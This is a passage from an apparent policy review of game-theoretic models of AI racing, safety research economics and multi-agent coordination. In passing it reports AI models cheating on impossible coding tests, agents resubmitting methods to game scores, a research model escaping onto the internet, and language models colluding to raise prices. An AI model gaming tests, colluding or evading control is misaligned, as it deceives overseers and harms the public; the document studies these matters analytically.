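Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progresses almost as fast as the racing firms do. If the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance, these firms stay close to the threshold, where the danger is small.

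### The threat of a new race

Firms can also base their choices on past behavior. In a *grim trigger* strategy, each firm paces as long as both always have, and races forever once either has raced. A firm that breaks away then gets the value of mutual racing, 0.34 in the example, instead of 0.40. The threat is credible because a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race too.

Fudenberg and Koh show that this works for a wide class of profit functions. If the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, the firms can pace jointly forever exactly when both prefer it to mutual racing at every capability level they will pass through. Below the lower cutoff, the threat of mutual racing is useless because the firms want to race.

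In the model, developers never have to carry out their threat to race, because each can see everything the others do. Real firms might mistake a rival's hiring or a large purchase of chips for the start of a race. Under a grim trigger, where one defection ends cooperation for good, that mistake would start a permanent race, so developers would need a milder response that they could call off.

The ability to cooperate can also harm the public. If firms discount the future lightly enough and development is profitable enough, both can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. Each relies on the other to let it have its turn. Firms able to trust each other therefore won't necessarily choose the safest form of cooperation, although the example's 30% discount rate is too high for this arrangement.

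### When a rival's progress is hidden

A developer can build and use a model internally for some time before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the rival can't see the capability, and it produces neither profit nor danger.

A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead because the rival can match its speed but not exceed it. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible whatever the delay. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. Between the cutoffs, as long as the hazard never reaches the upper one, pacing survives only if the delay is no longer than a limit, L*.

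The paper gives a formula for the limit but no numerical values. With the example's figures and a constant hazard, it comes to:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 5 months |
| 6% a year | 11 months |
| 7% a year | 2 years |
| 8% a year | 3.5 years |
| 9% a year | 6 years |

At a hazard of 9%, a firm that breaks away gets 0.34 if its rival responds at once and 0.42 if its rival never finds out. The limit is the delay at which the payoff from breaking away passes 0.40, the value of pacing. The longer the rival takes to find out, the closer the firms come to the prisoner's dilemma they would face if they could choose only once.

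Most of these limits look generous, but they would shrink in proportion if profits, discounting and the hazard all sped up together. At ten times the speed, a limit of five months would become about two weeks. A year of racing probably adds much more than 20% to a frontier developer's profit in 2026, so the real limit could be short.

The assumption that internal models pose no danger is also unrealistic. The research model that got onto the internet in September was still in OpenAI's own systems. If hidden models can cause a disaster, cheating is less attractive because the cheater runs that risk sooner. But a hidden model that also speeds up research makes cheating more attractive, since the cheater builds its lead faster.

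Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an embedded evaluator. This is compatible with the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which such openness could make racers less careful, because those racers choose only once. If developers can respond to each other, they can use the same information to deter each other from breaking away.

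### Trusting a rival to stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what makes it hard. In this earlier model, published in July, each of two firms races at full speed until it stops for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped.

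If each firm knows that the other is rational and sees at once when the other stops, the race ends by the point where continuing is unprofitable even against a rival that has already stopped. At that point, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will too.

This certainty disappears if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. In the paper's numerical example, where detecting a stop takes two years on average, every equilibrium is an endless race if firms put the chance that their rival is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17%, a firm may be willing to stop first, and an endless race between two rational firms becomes less likely the more confident each is that the other is rational.

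These levels of trust are low because the example assumes extreme danger. With time measured in years, its hazard implies a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. With a hazard of 25% a year and the profit and discount rates used earlier, the levels rise to 78% and 88%. Firms would therefore need to be fairly confident in each other even at a danger few companies would tolerate in any other product.

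When trust between firms is low, partial improvements in monitoring can make matters worse. In the paper's example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If detecting whether a rival has stopped takes three years on average, both firms can agree to stop on the same day, because waiting to check is too dangerous. If detection takes less than about 2.3 years, each firm prefers to wait and check, so the agreement fails and every equilibrium is a race. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection takes less than about seven months.

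*Racing to Ruin* also considers a danger that remains after everyone has stopped. A firm then weighs its gain from continuing against the *increase* in danger, which matters less when the firm has less future left to lose. Suppose another year of racing would raise profits by 15% and add 3 percentage points to the annual hazard, and the discount rate is 10%. A firm already facing a 5% hazard would stop, while one facing a 20% hazard would continue. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. In their September model, safety eventually catches up and removes the danger, so a pause always has some benefit.

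### Which assumptions favour restraint

The September model has only two firms, and adding a third would have mixed effects on restraint. Suppose each rival's racing took 10% a year from a firm's profit. If three firms all raced, none would gain, so they would prefer joint pacing at any hazard above zero. But a single firm could still push the frontier past the threshold, and each firm would need to be confident that two rivals would hold back, instead of one. On balance, assuming two firms probably makes restraint look easier than it is.

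The model also makes restraint look easier by assuming that the firms know the hazard and where the threshold lies. If one firm thought the hazard was 9% a year and the other thought it was 4%, the second would race, and the threat of a renewed race wouldn't deter it. Real developers can't yet agree on how to measure capability, let alone on how much of it is safe.

Restraint in the model also depends on no firm being able to win for good. A lead raises a firm's profit, but its rival can always respond. If a firm could turn a lead into lasting domination, the threat of a new race might come too late to deter it. The model therefore fits companies that compete for customers better than states that fear conquest.

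By contrast, the firms in the model treat a disaster only as a loss of profit. They give no weight to the deaths of the people who run them or to harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that took any social losses into account would pace more readily, so this assumption makes the model too pessimistic about restraint.

The last assumption is that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, and its effect is less clear. If a slowdown frees researchers to work on safety, the threshold will rise faster and pacing will be more attractive than the model implies. If safety researchers need more capable models to study, a slowdown will delay their work too. Firms might also leave safety research to each other, since both benefit from a higher threshold.

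### When waiting teaches a state how to be safe

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that compete to deploy a powerful technology and can learn more about it during the race. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology. It can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. Each period, it has some chance of moving up a level, and at the top level the technology is safe and certain to work. A disaster is worth −1 to both states, winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −e, where e is again enmity.

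In this model, a state waits because it might soon be able to win safely, not because anyone threatens to punish it. If two evenly matched rivals both wait, each is equally likely to win, so each has an expected loss of e/2, where e is how bad losing is relative to a disaster. Deploying a weaker version early might settle the race before the rival can win, but it might also cause a disaster. Suppose that losing is half as bad as a disaster and that early deployment has a 20% chance of ending the race, whether in victory or disaster. Deploying early then reduces a state's expected loss from losing the race by 20% of 0.25, or 0.05. Both states therefore wait if early deployment has at least a 5% chance of causing a disaster, provided the most powerful version is too dangerous for either to want to deploy.

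A state that has fallen behind can be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival. If it hates losing and its inferior technology has a decent chance of working, it may gamble on deploying it before its rival pulls further ahead. The leader may then also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger increases when it catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a laggard is harmless until it overtakes the leader. That assumption could be badly wrong if a weaker developer with poor safeguards can also cause a disaster.

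Making the technology safer can also raise the overall risk of disaster. In one of the draft's examples, states wait or deploy a weaker version if the most powerful one has a 25% chance of causing a disaster each time they use it. If researchers cut that chance to 15%, both states deploy it immediately, and the overall chance of disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%. Further improvements reduce the danger, because both states are already deploying the most powerful version without delay.

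These results describe the safest equilibrium Stafford and colleagues could find, so they show what rivals could achieve and may overstate how careful rivals would be. The draft also assumes that a fully safe version exists and that a state can reach it by waiting. The main results are similar in an extension without such a version, but states have less reason to hold back.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

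A leader might also persuade its rival to leave the race by sharing what it learns. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, names this idea after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power safely and checks that they aren't building weapons.

In one model, two states do research that brings immediate benefits and may eventually produce a transformative AI. Research sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race.

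The deal often holds only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, and a leader three discoveries ahead prefers to stop sharing because it has little to fear. Both keep the deal only when the gap is two. Raising the stakes can make a deal possible, since a leader with more to lose will share even when its rival is further behind. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm of losing from 4 to 1 in this example, the deal did not hold at any gap.

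Paying a laggard to stay out of the race can work less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid, the gap would grow until the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to enforce the agreement by threatening to race. For some parameter values, this agreement survives even if the leader can't detect secret research by the laggard, because cheating is expensive and risks an accident that would reveal it.

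Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first US and Soviet drafts would only have banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, objected and won a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although Kennedy had warned of a vast increase.

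The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker evidence than it may seem that rivals will hold back without an enforcer. Countries that renounced nuclear weapons had to accept inspections, and many had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Some research also suggests that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

The proposed AI deal also lets the leader continue at full speed. It could reduce accidents and the pressure to cut corners, but it wouldn't guarantee extra time for safety research. Because Stafford and Trager treat transformative AI as a prize for whoever reaches it, their model leaves out the danger that the winner loses control of it.

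## What technical safety work can change between rival developers

A better safety technique affects a race between developers only if it changes what they gain by racing, what they risk, or what they know about each other. In the race models, technical work can do this through four quantities:

| Quantity | Technical work that moves it | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tax | Mostly model training, but also cheaper tests and monitoring | A lower tax makes cutting corners less tempting |
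| Hazard once capabilities outrun safety | Model training, monitoring and security | A lower hazard makes a race less deadly but also more attractive |
| Speed of safety progress | Research on training, interpretability and testing | Faster progress favours pacing |
| Delay in seeing a rival's progress | Verification tools, and hardly any model training | A shorter delay makes it less profitable to break a pact |

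### What the safety tax consists of

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, treat the safety tax, which is what a developer gives up to make a system safer, as a split in spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps the developer beat its rivals. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* offers lost speed as another measure. For example, a precaution might set a developer back as much as slowing all its staff and computing power by 20%.

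Training a model to avoid known faults seems to reduce its abilities only a little. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten faults out of small models. The faults included deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. The agents found methods that reduced every fault, even though the researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. But a model could lose a little ability and still pass this check, and the check didn't cover other skills, such as programming.

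Sometimes the tax is negative. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of models that write out their reasoning before answering, which improves their performance and makes them easier for people to oversee.

Most of what a developer gives up for safety is probably time. If Anthropic postponed a flagship model by six weeks every year, it would lose about 12% of its pretraining time, though other research could continue. OpenAI paused for 11 days to repair the barriers around its models, and Anthropic delayed training a stronger model so that safety work could catch up. The expense of training a well-behaved model caused neither delay. Better training methods would shorten such delays only if they also made developers more confident that the next model was safe.

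### If safe models cost nothing extra

If training could make safe models as quick and cheap to build as unsafe ones, a developer would gain nothing by cutting corners, whatever its rivals did. Nobody would need to trust a competitor or pay for an inspector. This is the best case for relying on training, but reducing the extra time and cost of building safe models would also help.

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues can be used to estimate how much technical safety work reduces the chance of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* restates that model and interprets μ, the range of developers' capabilities, as a measure of how little safety slows a developer down. If two developers know each other's capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 1/μ − 1/(3μ²) when μ is at least 1. At μ = 1, that is 67%. Cutting the slowdown to a tenth raises μ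 to 10 and lowers the chance to about 10%. Once the slowdown is small, halving it roughly halves the risk.

With this improvement, the leader in the model still gives up the same amount of speed as before but gets more safety for it, until it is completely safe. Some risk remains as long as safety requires any loss of speed, because two developers may be so close that even a slight slowdown decides the race.

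Safety training could bring developers a net commercial gain if customers preferred safer models. Customers already have reason to avoid some of the faults that Chen and colleagues studied. A business doesn't want a model that invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in an email it was asked to summarise. Developers would train against these faults even if they cared only about sales. But when a model refuses to help a customer commit a crime, it mainly protects other people. Customers have even less reason to pay extra for a lower risk of losing control of AI, since they can't observe that risk and would share the benefit with everyone else.

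A safer model that sells better can also intensify the race. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that attempts to make AI safer sometimes advance its capabilities and bring the dangers sooner. It recommends that safety researchers try to avoid improving general capabilities. But some safety work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, also makes the model more useful, and developers adopt this kind of work most readily. Researchers who followed the advice strictly would have to give up much of this work.

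Cheap techniques are still valuable, because a developer may adopt them without any change in its incentives. Redwood Research thinks it reasonably likely that a few people inside AI companies could reduce the risk substantially in this way. But cost is a poor guide to what a developer will adopt under pressure from regulators or the public, because the developer will choose whatever satisfies them, even if another technique would reduce the risk more for the same money.

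### Spending safety on speed

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. For example, people who wear seat belts may drive a little less carefully, which offsets some of the protection. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues to explain how competition can make this effect much larger.

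In one model, a developer can get more performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes a system safer at any given level of performance, but it also lets a developer build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. Competition can push developers to do this until none of the extra safety is left.

Developers that already push performance as far as is practical can't respond to a safety improvement by pushing it further, so the improvement always reduces the risk they create. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when developers are reckless. If they are fairly careful, small improvements may only encourage them to take more risk. In some versions of the model the total risk rises, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

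In Gan's model, laboratories' reactions cancel only part of the benefit of better safety research. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and laboratories don't change their behaviour, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capabilities research from 50% to 61%, which brings the chance back up to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, this response cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. The true share may be lower, because laboratories in the model lose no revenue when they take computing power away from customers.

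Laboratories in Gan's model also race faster if safety research becomes less productive, because a month of delay then adds too little safety. The starting assumptions happen to put racing laboratories close to the point where waiting is most valuable to them, so making safety research either more or less productive weakens their reason to wait. With other assumptions, more productive safety research might slow them down.

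Risk compensation could do more harm if developers had been holding back. Consider Fudenberg and Koh's September model again, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. Suppose that the hazard is constant above the safety threshold and that a technical advance cuts it from 0.9 to 0.4. If one unit of time is ten years, as before, that is a cut from 9% to 4% a year. The figures below are arithmetic on the model, not estimates for real companies:

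| | Hazard of 0.9 | Hazard of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's payoff if both pace | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Each firm's payoff if both race | 0.345 | 0.417 |
| Chance of disaster within ten years if both race | 59% | 33% |
| Is permanent joint pacing an equilibrium? | Yes | No |

If the firms were already racing, the advance cuts the ten-year risk from 59% to 33%. If they were pacing, they faced no risk, and the advance leads them to start a race with a 33% risk. They choose to race because their payoff rises by about 4%, but everyone else is exposed to the risk too.

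The advance's effect therefore depends on what the firms would have done without it. With these numbers, it raises the expected ten-year risk if the chance that they would have paced was above about 44%. Developers in late 2026 have slowed down for weeks at a time but have no standing agreement to pace, so they are closer to racing, and such an advance would probably help. If they later agreed to pace, the same advance could undermine that agreement.

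A smaller cut, from 0.9 to 0.6, would still leave pacing possible, but only if firms could detect secret racing within about 11 months instead of six years.

Raising the safety threshold faster doesn't have this drawback. Even with a hazard of 0.4, pacing becomes possible again if g rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If g rises above 0.8, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.6 and 0.8, firms could settle into either pattern. Faster safety progress favours pacing, but racing can still continue if the hazard grows gradually from zero.

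The effect of safety research therefore depends on what it achieves. A method that lets developers build the next generation of models safely raises the threshold. A monitor that stops some of a dangerous model's attempts to cause harm lowers the hazard, which helps in a race but may weaken an agreement not to race.

These models give very different results for risk compensation. Developers offset none of the safety gain by taking more risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, about 30% of it in Gan's, and sometimes more than all of it in Fudenberg and Koh's. *Information in risky technology races*, which discusses the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, warns against relying too heavily on any single model and recommends testing the assumptions against real races. For risk compensation, that would mean observing whether developers speed up after a safety advance, which is hard to do while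 so much else is changing.

### How fast safety work can go

The experiment by Chen and colleagues also suggests that AI could greatly speed up some safety research. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and wrote up a proposed training method before seeing any results. It then trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

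Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, they also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal every time, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas.

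In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Within about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that produced the scores, and the audit covered only the ten faults, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but it has published the code for the automated researchers so that others can check how well they work.

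In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research means a higher g. But AI also speeds up capabilities research, and whether firms keep pacing depends on how far racing gets ahead of safety research. Suppose AI doubled the speed of both, while the hazard above the threshold stayed at 9% a year. By the same arithmetic, racing would be worth 0.53 to each firm and pacing 0.50, so the firms would not keep pacing together. Safety research would have to become about 2.2 times as fast for joint pacing to remain possible.

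Automation may also help safety research less than capabilities research. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because their training runs were short and the faults were easy to measure. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for several days, so each experiment would take much longer. Other faults have no test yet, so the agents would have nothing to optimise.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that alignment is harder to test than capabilities. Capabilities researchers can train a model, measure its performance and adjust the training, but alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it causes a catastrophe. They have to judge from indirect evidence whether a model is safe.

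Automated research could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones that people miss. Agents with the same weights and training data may also repeat each other's mistakes, in which case ten studies that agree are weaker evidence than they appear. Bowkis and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible programming tasks. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in only 2.4% of their agents' attempts. Most of the agents they caught had resubmitted a method in the hope of a luckier score.

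A mistaken assessment would be especially dangerous for developers that had agreed to pace their work. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know where the safety threshold is, but real firms could overestimate it and be in danger even if they kept their agreement.

In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that pre-release tests had not revealed such severe misalignment. It also found that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, and suspects that better training is the reason. Training may therefore be improving models faster than the tests needed to justify relying on them are improving.

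### Tools for seeing what a rival is doing

Verification tools can shorten the delay before developers discover that a rival is racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a hazard of 6% a year, a tool that cut this delay from a year to a month would make pacing possible without changing the AI or the developers' aims. With a hazard below 5%, the same tool would make no difference.

Rival developers need to observe each other's conduct, and model training can't make that possible, because a developer can build a well-behaved model in secret.

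Some safety measures are also easier to verify than others. Redwood Research has favoured AI control (safeguards designed to work even if the model is misaligned) partly because outsiders can evaluate control more reliably than alignment. An evaluator can have a team attack a monitoring system and count how often the attacks succeed. Establishing that a model will behave well in untested situations is much harder. Developers may therefore find it easier to agree on how they contain their models than on how well they have trained them, even if training matters more.

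In models by Emery-Xu and colleagues and others, learning more about a rival can also make a developer less careful. Ideally, a tool would reveal whether a developer is keeping its promise without revealing exactly how far along it is. If the agreement is about speed, it may be hard to reveal one without the other.

### The race to the top

Amodei believes one developer can improve its rivals' behaviour without an agreement, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic publishes a safety method, other companies can adopt it, which may reduce the money, time or performance they give up to make their models safe. Responsible practices also attract recruits, and sometimes customers and press attention, so rivals have a commercial reason to copy them. Detailed reports on risks help the public oversee the whole industry.

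Most of the evidence for this comes from Amodei himself, including his account of what happens when recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, likes this dynamic but worries that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which could give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about. Still, OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators, so developers do sometimes match a practice that puts a real burden on them.

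Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and is drawing its rivals into both. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think better practices justify speeding up the field. He adds that a company can race to the top from second place.

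Amodei agrees that a company can do this from behind, but says it is less effective. Their disagreement is partly about how much influence a developer would lose by staying slightly behind, and how much its lead speeds up everyone else. Neither estimates these effects. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's position creates danger, which supports Mowshowitz's view. But if an AI system a few weeks behind the frontier can also cause a disaster, a developer in second place creates danger too.

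Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about whether developers can make AI safe by building it carefully. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he finds no explanation of why Amodei expects the same of much more powerful ones. Spreading good practice could remove most of the danger if Amodei is right, but if he is wrong, it could make developers more confident without making their systems safe enough.

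The race to the top should work best for practices that require little sacrifice from developers and are easy for outsiders to see. A long slowdown is easy to see but requires a very large sacrifice. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, while Mowshowitz thinks its record is mixed. Even by Amodei's account, the company doesn't expect its example to be enough, since he also wants legislation to limit the speed of development.

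### Whose aims training serves

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out that a complete solution to alignment would still leave a governance problem, because nothing would guarantee that all developers used it. Even if they all did, and every model did exactly what its developer intended, each model would serve a developer that still wanted customers, investors and a lead over its rivals.

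In Papenhausen's model, with no risk of losing control, a party gains W by building alone and loses W by pausing alone, so it builds. The race could then no longer end in doom if loss of control were the only danger, but people could still use obedient models to attack or dominate a rival, and better training could make the models more useful for both purposes.

A developer could try to train its models to show restraint, for example by refusing to help build a successor faster than an agreed rate. That would bind the developer only until it retrained them. Claude Sonnet 5 needed about 2,400 training examples to change how an early version of Opus 4.8 behaved. That experiment made a model safer and didn't test removing restraint, but there is little reason to think removal would be much harder, so rivals would have to keep checking that the developer's models were still restrained.

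## Coordination among AI agents: training them or governing them

An AI agent can do exactly what its owner wants and still bring about a result its owner hates, because the result also depends on other people's agents. Two honest, capable agents may fail to reach a deal that both owners would have accepted. They may threaten each other until one carries out its threat. They may also cooperate well with each other at everyone else's expense.

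### Bargaining failure, escalation and collusion

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* explains bargaining failure with a game about two concertgoers. Both would rather go to a concert together than alone, but A prefers Bach and B prefers Stravinsky, and they have to choose at the same time. Some invented payoffs, with A's first in each pair:

| | B goes to Bach | B goes to Stravinsky |
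|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

Suppose A and B each send an agent to choose between a Bach concert, which splits the benefit more equally, and a Stravinsky concert, which gives the larger total. If A's agent always picks the most equal outcome and B's always picks the largest total, A and B end up at different concerts and both get nothing. Both rules are reasonable, and either would have worked if both agents had used it.

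An agreement to attend the same concert needs no enforcer, unlike the bakers' pact to close on Sundays, because anyone who leaves is worse off. The difficulty is choosing between two good equilibria when each party prefers a different one.

Failures like this become dangerous when the agents can hurt each other. Suppose one agent makes a final offer for dividing a territory, and war follows if the other refuses. The first agent offers 40%, which it thinks is fair, but the second has committed to refusing anything below 45%. They go to war, although both would have preferred either division to war. The second agent has a reason for its commitment, since an agent that accepts any offer invites bad ones. It could have acquired the commitment by competing with other agents in training, or by imitating people.

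An agent may also mistake a real threat for a bluff. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the danger to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when two governments that both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe came close to starting one. Real agents might fight a small war and then resume negotiating, but very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could make that impossible.

Greater intelligence may not help agents coordinate. Two brilliant negotiators could see that they need a common rule for dividing things, but each would favour the rule that suits it, so they would have to bargain over the rule too. Many advanced agents might be reasonable enough to settle on one anyway, but the Center doubts whether training will reliably produce such agents.

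Collusion differs from these failures because the agents' owners gain from it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which language models ran two competing firms. Both firms could make the same two products, but each had lower costs for a different one. The models couldn't communicate and nobody told them to collude, but they soon divided the market, with each firm concentrating on the product it made more cheaply.

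With Lin and colleagues' figures for demand and costs, two competing firms would charge 63.3 for each product and earn 1,444 each per round. If each firm made only the product that costs it less to make and behaved as a monopolist, the price would be 70 and each would earn 1,800. Both owners would be pleased with their agents, but buyers would pay higher prices. This outcome isn't a coordination failure between the firms, and training the agents to serve their owners better wouldn't prevent it.

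### Training agents to cooperate

Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out a research programme for these problems in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They wanted systems that can understand what others want, communicate with them and make credible promises. They also counted institutions among the tools, so the field has never relied on training alone.

Training can solve the concert problem if both agents learn the same rule. Agents that train together tend to do so, because they score badly whenever they fail to agree. Agents from rival developers may never train together, so they could learn different rules. The Center on Long-Term Risk points to a similar pattern among people. In experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, the average offer among Western university students is typically 42–48%. Across fifteen small-scale societies,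 average offers ranged from 25% to 57%. Some studies also find that people cooperate less with members of other cultures than with members of their own, although distrust of strangers could also explain this.

Developers could therefore agree on compatible rewards and training environments, or build one system together. The Center thinks they are in a better position to agree than their future AI systems will be, because they don't yet know which bargaining rule would favour them and they want to avoid a catastrophic conflict. But in a close race, each may commit to its own approach before seeing the other's, and a developer that expects to release many models may hold out for the rule it prefers.

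Training AI agents to avoid bargaining failures requires rival developers to agree on a rule, but this agreement is unusually easy to keep. Once other developers have adopted the rule, a developer that departs from it mostly hurts its own customers. An agreement is much harder to keep when the agents are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer can gain by selling an agent that takes advantage of other developers' agents.

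### What models do when the stakes sound high

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about AI risks. They picked out the risks that involve several parties from a public catalogue of about 1,600, and had GPT-5.1 write them up as stories structured as simple games. In one story, a defence minister must either limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

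In the main test, each model played once against a copy of itself, without communicating. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time, with large differences between games:

| Game | Average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98% | 2% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 85% | 20% |
| Chicken (each wants the other to back down, but a clash is worst for both) | 77% | 92% | 36% |
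| The concert game | 47% | 68% | 23% |
| Pure coordination (any shared choice will do) | 80% | 92% | 50% |
| No conflict | 100% | 100% | 96% |

More capable models weren't consistently better. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, scored 81% overall, while GPT-5.2 scored 63%.

A model that scores high in the prisoner's dilemma gives up an advantage for its own side. That works well against a copy of itself. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, scores fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. An owner whose agent keeps losing to less scrupulous agents has a reason to replace it, as in the clinic example.

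The researchers then told six of the models that the parties could exchange messages, sign contracts, pay each other, face penalties for breaking an agreement, or hear recommendations from a trusted mediator. Each of the five changes raised the score from its starting 62%, by between 3 points (contracts) and 31 points (the mediator). The mediator may have raised it most simply because models tend to follow advice from a source they are told to trust.

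In Chicken, the share of games that ended in a clash rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Models that expected the other side to back down often did not back down themselves. All these arrangements existed only as text in the prompt, and nobody collected a penalty or enforced a contract. The results therefore show how models respond to descriptions of institutions, which may differ from how they respond to real ones.

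### Models in the race game that people played

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the race game that people had played for a £2 prize. Fernández Domingos and Han, who ran the human experiment, also worked on this one. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

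Most of the models were also more predictable than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, and people used all eleven. Nearly all the games played by the two Claude models followed one of two patterns.

Claude Opus 5 played unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was 10%, and almost never when it was 90%. This makes sense for the two players, because in a nine-round race with a 10% maximum, two players who always play unsafely can expect about 61 points each, slightly more than if both always play safely. With a 90% maximum, they can expect far less. People had responded much less to the risk. A model that calculates like this could be safer than a person when the danger is clear and falls on the player. The game doesn't show what the model would do if the danger fell on outsiders, because it has none.

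Changing a short description of the company's executive could affect a model's play more than switching models did. Across seven models, five of them from the main comparison, replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their full comprehension test only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the race only 22% of the time. Its play also changed when the researchers swapped the letters for the safe and unsafe options. The newer models may understand the game much better, but sensible-looking moves aren't enough to show that.

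### From prompts to dispositions

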